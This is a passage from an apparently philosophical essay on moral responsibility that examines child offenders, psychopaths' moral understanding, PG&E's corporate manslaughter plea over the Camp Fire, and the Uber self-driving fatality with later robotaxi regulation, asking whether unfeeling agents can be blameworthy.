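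Delon objects that the boys may have been responsible. On a quality-of-will theory, somebody who does the wrong thing for evil reasons is at least somewhat responsible for it. The court also convicted them, presumably partly because of their motives. If they were not responsible, Delon thinks it is not obvious that their motives were immoral rather than pathological. People could still feel antipathy towards the boys, but Rowlands would need to argue that this antipathy was a moral judgement.

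Delon also doubts that anything follows about animals. Adults have a practical reason to call a child's motives good or bad before he is fully responsible, because doing so helps teach him to become responsible. They have no such reason to judge the motives of a chimpanzee that will never join the moral community.

The conviction proves little, since English law would have exempted the same boys a year earlier. The evidence about what Venables understood is a bigger problem for Rowlands. If Venables knew that killing James was wrong, he had far more moral understanding than Rowlands attributes to any animal. A three-year-old who pushes his baby sister downstairs out of jealousy would be a clearer case of someone too young to be responsible. But his motive is much less obviously evil, and Rowlands needs an example in which the motive is evil and the child is not responsible.

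### Robert Harris

In 1978 Robert Harris and his brother wanted a car for a bank robbery in San Diego. They took one from two sixteen-year-old boys who were eating hamburgers in it. Harris shot both boys dead and soon afterwards ate the rest of their food. He told his brother it would be amusing to dress up as policemen and break the news to the boys' parents. California executed him in 1992.

Gary Watson made Harris the central example of his essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). Watson expects readers to feel outrage when they know only about the murders, and to become less certain when they learn about Harris's life. His father beat him, his mother rejected him, and other inmates raped him in a youth prison as a teenager. His sister remembered a sensitive boy who had cried when Bambi's mother died. This history makes the killer a victim as well, though it doesn't make the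 murders any less cruel. It also makes readers wonder what they would have become in his place.

Watson found a paradox in Strawson's account of blame. If blaming someone means making a moral demand of him, it seems to require that he can understand and respond to that demand. An ordinary thief who is capable of shame meets this condition, but a killer as heartless as Harris apparently does not. Extreme evil therefore seems to exempt people from blame.

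One response is to deny that blame requires a target who belongs to the moral community. Delon reports another from Michael McKenna, who thinks that Harris was outside the moral community but was capable of taking part in it. On this view, Harris understood other people's values and repudiated them. His joke about the parents gives McKenna some support, because Harris could hardly have found the idea funny without knowing what the news would do to them. It is weaker evidence that he could see their grief as a reason not to kill, because a person can predict exactly how much something will hurt without regarding that as a reason against doing it.

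Harris does better than the ten-year-olds on some of the six questions. He acted, he knew the shots would kill, and he could easily have taken the car without firing. He could also say what he had done and why. It is uncertain whether he could have held back because killing was wrong. He might well have held back if a police car had driven past, but that would only show that he could respond to a threat.

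### What psychopaths know

Clinicians use "psychopathy" for a personality pattern that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and impulsive antisocial behaviour. Forensic researchers usually measure it with a checklist Robert Hare developed, on which a trained rater scores twenty items from an interview and the person's records. Psychopathy is therefore a matter of degree, and a "psychopath" in a study is usually someone whose score exceeds a chosen cut-off. Watson's argument about Harris does not depend on such a diagnosis.

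Psychologists have used a test designed for children, the moral/conventional test, to try to find out whether psychopaths understand morality. A child hears about somebody who pulls another child's hair or talks in class. The researcher asks whether this was wrong, how serious it was and why, and, most importantly, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that children as young as three reliably tell the two kinds of act apart, saying that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it but pulling hair is not.

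The test is attractive because it seems to separate knowing that an act is wrong from knowing that somebody has forbidden it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave it to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his psychopathic participants as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having a psychopathic disorder. The psychopaths failed to separate the two kinds of act, and they mentioned the welfare of victims less often than the other offenders did. Blair attributed this to a lack of empathy. Somebody who does not respond to other people's distress may learn that hitting is against the rules without learning why it differs from talking in class.

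But if the psychopaths thought that all wrongs were merely breaches of rules, they should have said that hitting was acceptable whenever the teacher allowed it. Instead, they tended to say that talking in class was wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to seem reformed to be released sooner. Levy points out that the answers could equally mean that psychopaths see every rule as moral. Blair's study had too few participants to settle the matter.

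In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl published a larger study of 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out which. A prisoner could therefore no longer make a good impression by calling every act wrong. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners did, so the study failed to reproduce the deficit Blair had reported.

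Levy argues that the new design also changed what the test measures. Blair had asked his participants what they thought was wrong, whereas these prisoners had to work out what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a community will condemn without sharing its beliefs, and an intelligent psychopath could do the same. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist also did somewhat worse, as one would expect if empathy helps when intelligence is not enough.

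This objection is fair, but it shows only that prisoners who sort the acts correctly may not believe what they say. It does not vindicate Blair's result. Levy predicts that psychopaths with no reason to make a good impression would deny that some moral rules bind them at all. This prediction would be difficult to test in prison, where almost everyone has such a reason.

The test itself can also be criticized. Its designers assumed that moral rules are serious, concern people's welfare and hold whatever an authority says, but these features often don't go together. As Levy points out, pinching someone hurts them but is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour, and boxers can give one another permission to punch. So a person may understand morality and still fail the test, or pass it while understanding only part of morality.

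Later work mostly counts against the idea that psychopaths cannot tell right from wrong. In 2020 Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths reviewed research that used Hare's checklist and found little support for the common belief that people with high scores have no conscience. Some studies do find differences. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that, among members of the public, psychopathic traits affected some judgements about causing distress. It suggests that standard moral dilemmas miss this because people can solve them by abstract reasoning.

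A more direct test of Levy's suggestion is to ask some people whether they personally find an act acceptable and others whether society would. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that did this with American online workers. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. But few online workers have committed murder, so their answers may reveal little about someone like Harris.

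These studies make it likely that most psychopathic offenders know which acts other people consider seriously wrong. That knowledge would meet the standard that the Australian High Court chose for children, and criminal courts generally treat psychopaths as responsible. The studies provide much less evidence about whether psychopaths can treat another person's suffering as a reason, because someone can sort a list of acts correctly without caring about any of them.

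### Whether psychopaths deserve blame

Levy thinks we should excuse at least some psychopaths from most of the blame that other offenders would deserve, even if these psychopaths have some moral knowledge. He starts from the idea that blame depends on the content of an act, which in turn depends on what the agent intended and what he considered relevant. A man who carries on despite knowing that his victim's pain is a reason to stop shows ill will. If a psychopath has only learned that hurting people is against the rules, his act expresses only disregard for a rule.

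Levy's second argument concerns what it means to harm a person. People remember their past and make plans, so an injury can ruin a career or a marriage as well as cause pain. Levy thinks psychopaths have trouble with what psychologists call mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future. He concludes that they do not fully understand what a person is or why persons matter. On this view, when a psychopath intends to hurt someone, his intention is more like an intention to hurt an animal.

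The second argument seems too broad. A swindler who wins a widow's trust over several months to take her savings must understand that she has hopes for her future, because he exploits them. Threats and blackmail also work only on people who care about what will happen to them. If psychopaths can do these things well, they have some idea of what a person is, although they may not see why it should matter to them. Levy's argument is more convincing for offenders who act on impulse and seem unable to look far ahead even in their own lives.

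Matthew Talbert thinks that contempt is enough for blame, so he holds psychopaths blameworthy, just as other attributionists hold JoJo blameworthy. A psychopath can usually see that a blow will hurt and can judge that this is no reason to hold back. On his view, a psychopath's inability to see that other people matter is no excuse, because it explains the contempt without removing it.

David Shoemaker complicates this with an example. Suppose that aliens who share most of our morality also believe that walking on grass is wrong because of what it does to the grass. We can learn to predict when they will object, but we cannot see bent grass as a reason to stay off the lawn. If we cross it anyway, it would be odd for the aliens to accuse us of contempt for grass. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths may be in a similar position with regard to people.

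Talbert can answer this example only if people and grass differ in a relevant way. One difference is that psychopaths have interests and object when others hurt them. They know what pain is like and why someone would want to avoid it, whereas we have no such knowledge of grass. A psychopath who complains about a beating and then beats somebody else seems to think that pain matters when it is his. That looks much more like contempt than our walking across a lawn does. Levy could reply that the psychopath still cannot grasp why another person's pain should matter too.

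Shoemaker's position lies between these views, because he thinks a psychopath can be responsible in some of the three senses but not others. A psychopath's cruelty may be attributable to him, so disdain for his character is fitting. He can often give his reasons, so he is at least partly answerable. But he lacks the empathy that accountability requires, so anger that demands acknowledgement from him is misplaced.

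This position fits the mixed reactions Watson describes better than either extreme, but it may be hard to live by. If a psychopath kills a woman's husband, she is unlikely to limit herself to disdain, and Talbert would say she has no reason to.

The disagreement becomes sharper for a being that knows norms but feels nothing. On Levy's view, such a being would not be fully blameworthy. It might know every moral rule and still resemble the anthropologist, who knows what a community condemns without condemning it himself. At most, people might blame it for breaking a rule it knew.

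Talbert's view requires judgements about what counts as a reason, but not feelings as such. If a being judged that a person's pain was no reason to stop, its victim could resent that judgement. But a being would express no contempt if it only produced correct statements about norms and had no view about whether those norms mattered. A psychopath's contempt is easier to recognise because he plainly wants things and puts his own wants first.

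On Shoemaker's view, the being would not be accountable, because it would have no empathy. Its actions might not be attributable to it either, because it would care about nothing, although it could perhaps have commitments without feelings. It could still be answerable if it weighed reasons and could explain why it had not acted differently.

Some philosophers doubt that a moral agent needs empathy. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that many autistic people have difficulty with empathy but are conscientious because they treat other people's interests as reasons to act. If she is right, a being without fellow feeling could still be morally competent. But autistic people who have trouble reading other people's feelings often still care about them, so they are not good examples of beings that feel nothing for others. A more useful test would be whether the being has ever given up a goal because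 achieving it would hurt someone, when no rule forbade the harm and nobody would have found out.

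## A company convicted of manslaughter

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of California, pleaded guilty in June 2020 to the involuntary manslaughter of 84 people who died in the Camp Fire of November 2018. The fire started under one of the company's power lines. Unlike a psychopath, who at least feels his own pain, a company has no nerves and presumably feels nothing. If PG&E was morally as well as legally guilty, then a moral agent does not need feelings.

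### A worn hook

At about 6.15 on the morning of 8 November 2018, an iron hook holding up a live 115,000-volt line broke on a transmission tower in the Feather River Canyon. The line arced against the steel tower and showered molten metal on the grass. According to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020), the fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than an hour and a half. It destroyed about 18,800 buildings.

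The hook was about 97 years old. PG&E had bought the line in 1930 and had no record of who made the hook or from what metal. As the hook swung in the wind over the years, the edge of the hole it hung from had cut about 14/16 of an inch into its metal, which was 15/16 of an inch thick according to the original drawings.

PG&E knew that such hooks wore out. In 1987 its laboratory photographed similar wear on hooks from another line. In June 2018, five months before the fire, the laboratory studied worn plates of the kind the hooks hang from and estimated that they would last 97 to 100 years. Nobody ordered a check of the oldest hooks and plates. The company had also cut back its inspections. In 1987 its rules required workers to patrol this line three times a year and climb a twentieth of the towers each year. From 2005 the rules required a detailed inspection every five years and a patrol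 in each year between, with no routine climbing.

In 2010, consultants advised the company to climb its towers every three to five years and to test a sample of the oldest. A senior director later said their data on failures were too poor to justify large investments. The district attorney conceded that this criticism might be fair, but thought nobody needed good data to know that old equipment needs more attention.

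This is a prosecutor's account, but PG&E pleaded guilty as charged. The Utility Reform Network (2020), a consumer group that opposed giving PG&E a safety certificate, stressed what the plea meant. A company recklessly causes a fire only if it is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it, and it is guilty of manslaughter only if it falls so far short of ordinary care that its conduct amounts to disregard for human life.

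### The plea and the sentence

PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, pleaded guilty on the company's behalf to each of the 84 deaths separately, which took more than 28 minutes, according to WGCU (2020). "Our equipment started that fire," he told the court. Johnson had joined the company in 2019, after the fire, so he was not confessing to anything he had done himself.

A court cannot imprison a company, and PG&E declined probation, so the only punishment left was a fine. KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Counts of Manslaughter in Camp Fire* (2020) reported that no executive faced charges or jail and that critics thought the punishment too lenient. The fine was about $3.5 million, the maximum, and KQED reported another $500,000 for the costs of the investigation. PG&E's bankruptcy settlements set aside far more, $13.5 billion, for wildfire victims.

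The prosecutors had considered charging individuals. Under California law, an officer is guilty of a company's crime only if he took part in it, or knew about the conduct and had control over it. The district attorney believed the wear had been visible for at least 50 years and that scores of employees should have been in a position to see it, but none had recorded it. One division maintained the towers and another the power lines, and each assumed the other was responsible for the hooks. Committees made many of the important decisions, some more than 20 years before the fire.

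At some point somebody had bolted new plates to the tower to replace holes that the hooks had worn away, so the district attorney's conclusion that apparently nobody had noticed the wear cannot be quite right. But PG&E had no record of who did this or when, which left the prosecutors with no individual to charge. Instead they attributed the knowledge and the recklessness to "the corporation as an entity".

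### How the law gives a company a mind

Legal systems have several ways of deciding what a company knew or intended. American federal courts mainly look at its employees. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company for illegal rebates that one of its managers had arranged. Under this rule, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The rule is easy to apply, but a company can be convicted even if it did everything possible to prevent the crime. The rule also requires a guilty employee, and the prosecutors in Butte County could not find one.

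In 1987 a federal appeals court dealt with this problem by allowing a jury to add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. PG&E's knowledge was also divided among its employees. Laboratory staff knew how fast the plates wore, asset managers knew how old the line was, and others knew that the canyon was dry and windy. Together these facts implied that the tower was dangerous. But nobody may ever have put them together, in which case it is hard to see how the company could have knowingly ignored the danger. Adding up employees' knowledge therefore risks treating a failure to notice a danger as a decision to disregard it.

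English courts traditionally attributed to a company only the faults of its most senior officers. In 1971 the House of Lords held that a shop manager's carelessness about the price of washing powder was not the carelessness of Tesco, his employer, because he was too junior. This rule made it hard to convict large companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The prosecution of the ferry company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because nobody senior enough was personally guilty of the crime. PG&E might well have escaped conviction under this rule, for much the same reason that its executives were never charged.

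Under other laws, a company's guilt depends on how it operates. Under a 2007 statute, a company in the United Kingdom can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how it organises its activities causes a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Australia's federal criminal code allows prosecutors to rely on a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. This approach seems to suit PG&E best, because the district attorney accused it of a culture of "elevating profits over safety". Its weakness is that "culture" can describe almost anything people in a company usually do, including things nobody there decided on.

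These rules set the conditions for convicting a company, but they do not show that it is a moral agent, just as the verdict at Savigny did not show that the sow was one.

### Three conditions and a vote

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a philosophical account of when a group is fit to be held responsible in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They set three conditions:

1. The group faces a morally significant choice, in which it could do something right or wrong.
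2. It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

PG&E seems to meet all three. It could inspect and replace its oldest equipment or leave it in place, and since January 2017 a statute had required it to minimise the risk of catastrophic wildfires. It had ranked wildfire as its top risk in its own reports since 2006 and listed inspections as a remedy. It also had control, since it could change how often it inspected the line. It had replaced the cable on some stretches, but only because new rules forced it to. This shows that the company could respond to a regulator, but not that it could respond to the danger to people in Paradise.

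List and Pettit argue that a group can hold a judgement that differs from its members' judgements. This answers those who could object that managers did all this judging and choosing, leaving nothing for the company to do. In one of Pettit's examples, three workers who own a firm must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree that they should do so if, and only if, the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can bear the loss.

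| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each worker is consistent, because each rejects one of the three requirements and therefore rejects the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each requirement and a majority also rejects the sacrifice, so the firm would contradict itself if it adopted every majority view. It could vote only on the sacrifice itself, in which case it would keep the pay rise but have no consistent set of reasons for doing so. Or it could vote on the three requirements and accept what follows from them. It would then give up the pay rise, although every member thinks this is the wrong decision.

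List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is general. No voting procedure can guarantee that a group's views will be complete and consistent if it lets members hold any consistent views, counts everyone's vote equally, and settles each linked proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. Its views still depend on what its members think and on the procedure they use, but nobody can work them out from what most members think about each question.

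The example shows that a group can have a judgement of its own, but it does not fit the neglected hooks very well. The three workers considered the question and reached an answer, whereas PG&E's two divisions each left the hooks to the other. That looks more like the company failing to consider the question than making a judgement. The decision to inspect the line less often is a better example of a company's judgement. It was a written policy that applied whatever individual employees thought of it and remained in force as the people who had adopted it left.

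### Whether company guilt is shorthand

A sceptic may say that "PG&E is guilty" is short for "some people at PG&E are guilty", just as "the White House is angry" means that some people who work there are angry. NTD's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Counts of Involuntary Manslaughter in California Wildfire* reports that Johnson accepted responsibility at the hearing "on behalf of the 23,000 men and women of PG&E". His words might suggest that he took the same view, but he can hardly have meant that all 23,000 were guilty, because many of them must have had nothing to do with power lines.

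The usual reply is that sometimes there are no guilty individuals for the phrase to stand for. The grand jury heard nearly 100 witnesses, and the prosecutors still lacked the evidence to charge any individual. The sceptic can answer that many people may each have been a little to blame. Perhaps an inspector hurried, a manager cut a budget and an engineer filed a report without sending it on. None of them would have committed manslaughter, but small faults can combine to cause a deadly fire, just as a moment's inattention can cause a fatal car crash. The scale of the disaster therefore doesn't prove that any person or thing was guilty to the same degree.

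This answer is plausible for the hooks, but less so for a policy that no single person controlled. It fails for the three workers if they vote on the requirements. If giving up the pay rise turned out to be a terrible mistake, the firm's judgement could not be described as just the workers' own, since each of them had thought it wrong. They could be blamed only for the different fault of choosing a bad procedure.

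List and Pettit also argue, on practical grounds, that if the law held only individuals responsible, people could arrange their work so that the organisation did great harm and none of them was guilty. This is a good reason for the law to punish companies, which it can do without letting guilty individuals go. But it would be just as good a reason if companies were not moral agents, so it cannot show that they are.

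### Whether a guilty party must be able to feel

List and Pettit do not include feelings among their conditions. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that this is a serious omission. She imagines a creature that gives to charity, apologises for its mistakes and otherwise behaves exactly like a human moral agent, but has no experiences. Her main target is algorithms, but her argument, if sound, also applies to a company considered apart from its members.

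Véliz argues that a responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which a creature without feelings cannot do. To understand what it means to hurt someone, it would have to know what pain is like, which it can only learn from experience. It would also have to care about something, and nothing matters to a creature that cannot feel. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. Véliz does not think an agent must have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like in general.

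Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the fullest recent reply. She argues that a moral agent needs four abilities: to act, to use moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to understand why things are wrong. She thinks none of them requires experience. When we think about another person's pain, we do not feel it, but we know that they want it to stop, how it affects what they do and that causing it is bad. A being without feelings could know these things too. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although nobody can imagine what being an octopus is like.

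Véliz can say that people understand the octopus because they have felt some pain of their own. Semler answers that a little experience explains only a little understanding. Someone who has been sad cannot claim on that basis to understand severe depression, so understanding it must depend mostly on something other than the memory of sadness. This is true, but it does not fully answer Véliz. A little experience may be necessary for understanding that anything can be bad for anyone, even if it is not enough for understanding depression. Semler admits that her view is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks her opponents must explain why only experience could provide moral understanding.

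They also disagree about motivation. Véliz follows Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Semler can accept that an agent needs desires as well, because she thinks desires need not be felt. A person who wants a marker to write on a whiteboard usually feels nothing in particular, but the desire still makes her look for one. In the same way, a being without feelings could want other people to be well. Semler is right if a desire is whatever helps produce action in this way, but Véliz has the stronger argument if wanting something for its own sake means that it matters to you.

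Companies are an imperfect test of this dispute because the people in them can feel. An engineer who can imagine being trapped by a fire might bring that thought to a meeting. Semler notes that people who think moral agency requires consciousness could use this to explain how companies can be moral agents. But the engineer's feelings help only if the company's procedures let them affect what it does. At PG&E, a lineman who worried about a hook would have had to find out which division was responsible for it. Semler leaves open whether companies are moral agents, but says that if they are not, it is not because they lack consciousness.

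### Guilt without the feeling

Some philosophers think that a moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation. In a 2017 paper, Björnsson and Hess accept this for the sake of argument and try to show that companies can meet the condition. As LeBar (2019) explains, they also accept that the company itself must have these attitudes. It is not enough for its employees to feel ashamed of what it did.

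Björnsson and Hess argue that a company's expressions of guilt "need not be mere crocodile tears", because a company could have a state that functions as guilt does in a person. A person who feels guilty believes that she has done wrong, keeps coming back to it, admits it, tries to make amends and changes how she behaves. A company might accept in its official decisions that it had wronged people, keep the matter on the board's agenda, compensate the victims and rewrite the rules that led to the harm. It could also have a version of indignation, protesting when others treated it unfairly and demanding that they put things right. Björnsson and Hess argue that anyone who already accepts that companies have beliefs and desires, because some of their states function as beliefs and desires, should accept this too.

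Critics will say that this leaves out the pain of guilt, which is the part that matters. A man who compensated his victims and changed his habits without feeling any discomfort would have behaved well, but his victims might doubt that he was sorry. How serious this objection is depends on what people want from a wrongdoer, since a company can acknowledge a wrong and stop doing it but cannot suffer for it.

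Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, thinks both sides are partly right. Companies can do blameworthy things, but they lack the capacities that would make them fitting targets of angry blame. He calls this a paradox and argues that it disappears once we accept there is more than one kind of responsibility. In terms of his earlier distinctions, a company might be answerable, because it can give reasons for its policies, but not accountable, because it has no empathy.

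Even if companies can have something that works like guilt, PG&E may not have had it. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people, and in 2016 a jury convicted the company of federal crimes, including failures in inspection and record keeping. PG&E was still on probation for those crimes when the hook broke. A person who felt guilty about one neglected pipe would probably worry about other old equipment, but the district attorney found that the convictions had changed nothing on the electrical side of the business.

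After the Camp Fire, PG&E inspected its network more closely and found worn hooks throughout it. Johnson told the court that the company was "deeply, deeply sorry" (Courthouse News, 2020). *Corporate Sincerity*, a paper on when to believe such statements, proposes that a company is sincere if the values it expresses actually guide what it says and does. By this standard, the evidence about PG&E is mixed at best. Four months before the plea, Johnson had said of another fire that "sometimes things just break", and that spring the state regulator said the company seemed reluctant to acknowledge its failings. ABC10 later reported that the grand jury's records remained sealed because of a lawsuit PG&E had funded.

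The closer inspections are better evidence of concern than the apology, but the company also had to satisfy judges, regulators and creditors. *Corporate Moral Credit* argues that a company can deserve credit even if it also cares about profit, since people often do the right thing from mixed motives. PG&E would have a stronger claim to credit if it had replaced dangerous equipment at its own expense before anyone outside the company knew about it, which the laboratory's findings gave it the chance to do in the summer of 2018.

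Dozens of people spoke at the court hearings about relatives who had died in the fire. They could reasonably ask PG&E why it had left the hook there for so long, and its records and managers could provide at least part of the answer. If Shoemaker is right, though, the company was not a fitting target for their anger. Johnson could feel the force of what they said, but he had not worked for PG&E when the fire started.

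## A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, called it the first recorded death involving a self-driving vehicle. The car was a Volvo in which Uber, the ride-hailing company, had installed experimental driving software. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the software failed. The software was driving the car, whereas at PG&E people had made the decisions that left the old hooks in place, even if prosecutors could not say which people.

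### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash using data from the car. The timeline in the table comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, just under the limit, and street lamps lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
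|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately moving along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
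| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; hard braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm and plan to slow down gradually |

The radar detected Herzberg when she was still more than 100 metres away, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It used an object's past movements to predict its path, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as something that had only just appeared. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of its predictions put her in front of the car.

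Uber had also done very little to prepare the software for people who cross the road away from a crossing. The NTSB found that this was why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. If it had consistently classified her as one, it might have predicted from her speed that she would walk into the car's lane.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before it could brake hard when a collision suddenly seemed imminent. The car used that second to check the hazard and look for another path, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The operator got no warning during the delay. If hard braking could still prevent a crash afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car had not braked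 hard and was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit Herzberg.

The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but the difference from the real crash is large. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

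Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television program. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information about the driving system, but its data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

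### Who answered for the death

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. The NTSB does not assign blame, so these findings are only about causes.

In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But in 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

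Vasquez could clearly be blamed. She had agreed to watch the road, she knew why it mattered and she could have put her phone away. But Uber had made her inattention likely. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching it, which is known as automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and although it had video of its operators, it rarely checked what they were doing. On her previous lap that night, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road.

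Uber's failures show that other people deserved blame too, but they do not remove much of Vasquez's, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Elish is mainly concerned with operators who had little control over the outcome. Vasquez does not fit that description well, since she could have prevented the crash by doing her job, but the criminal case still left all the blame on her.

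### Cars without drivers in 2026

Robotaxis now carry passengers through many American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, so if one kills a pedestrian, there may be no operator to charge, unlike in the Tempe crash. The same problem has already come up with minor offences. Police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. State law required them to give the citation to a licensed person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

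Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a self-driving car's manufacturer. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must send each notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car might injure someone. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit. The notice itself carries no fine, according to the motoring site Wheelfront.

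Parking offences never raised this problem, because a city can ticket a car's owner without knowing who parked the car. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the DMV can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. In November 2026, the DMV used these stronger powers to order Waymo off the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.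 The order was to last until Waymo could show that its cars handled such situations safely.

Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also suspended freeway trips in other states. It had already paused freeway trips in May over safety concerns about construction sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). By late November it had sent new software to its whole fleet of about 3,000 cars, as the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026).

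The DMV's order, like the Italian court's decision about the bear JJ4, concerned future danger. Confining JJ4 protected people from only one bear, but a fault in Waymo's software may affect thousands of cars, so it made sense to restrict the whole fleet because of what four cars did. A DMV spokesperson called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times). A company can have that duty even if no one was to blame for the original mistake.

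### The six questions

The Uber car acted only in a limited sense. It steered, followed a route and chose paths around obstacles while nobody was controlling it. But it did these things because Uber had built it to, whereas the lion hunts because it is hungry.

It is also doubtful that the car knew what it was doing. The software detected an object with a position and a speed, but never classified it as a person. A human driver who honestly made this mistake might have an excuse. But for the car, even the correct label would only have changed its prediction of how the object would move. Nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that the software understood what a collision would mean for Herzberg.

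The car could not grasp that hitting the pedestrian was wrong. The one-second delay reflected a judgement about risk that people at Uber had made before the drive began. It made unnecessary braking less likely but slowed the car's response to real hazards.

The fourth question is whether the car could have stopped for a moral reason. It could brake, and it might have done so in time if Herzberg had been on a marked crossing. By Fischer and Ravizza's test, it therefore responded to some differences in its circumstances. But the moral reason to stop was the danger to Herzberg's life, which was the same wherever she crossed. The car's response depended instead on how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

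A careful driver could have braked or steered around Herzberg, so there was an acceptable alternative. She had broken a rule by crossing there, but this did not justify hitting her. The norm against endangering pedestrians applied to Vasquez and Uber. The car ought to have stopped only in the sense that any machine ought to work properly.

The car left a better record of its last seconds than any human driver could have given. Investigators could tell to a tenth of a second how it had classified Herzberg. But the record is an account of causes, and the car could not offer it as a reason or understand why anyone wanted it. To learn why the software had suppressed hard braking, investigators had to ask Uber, just as the judge at Savigny had to question the sow's owner.

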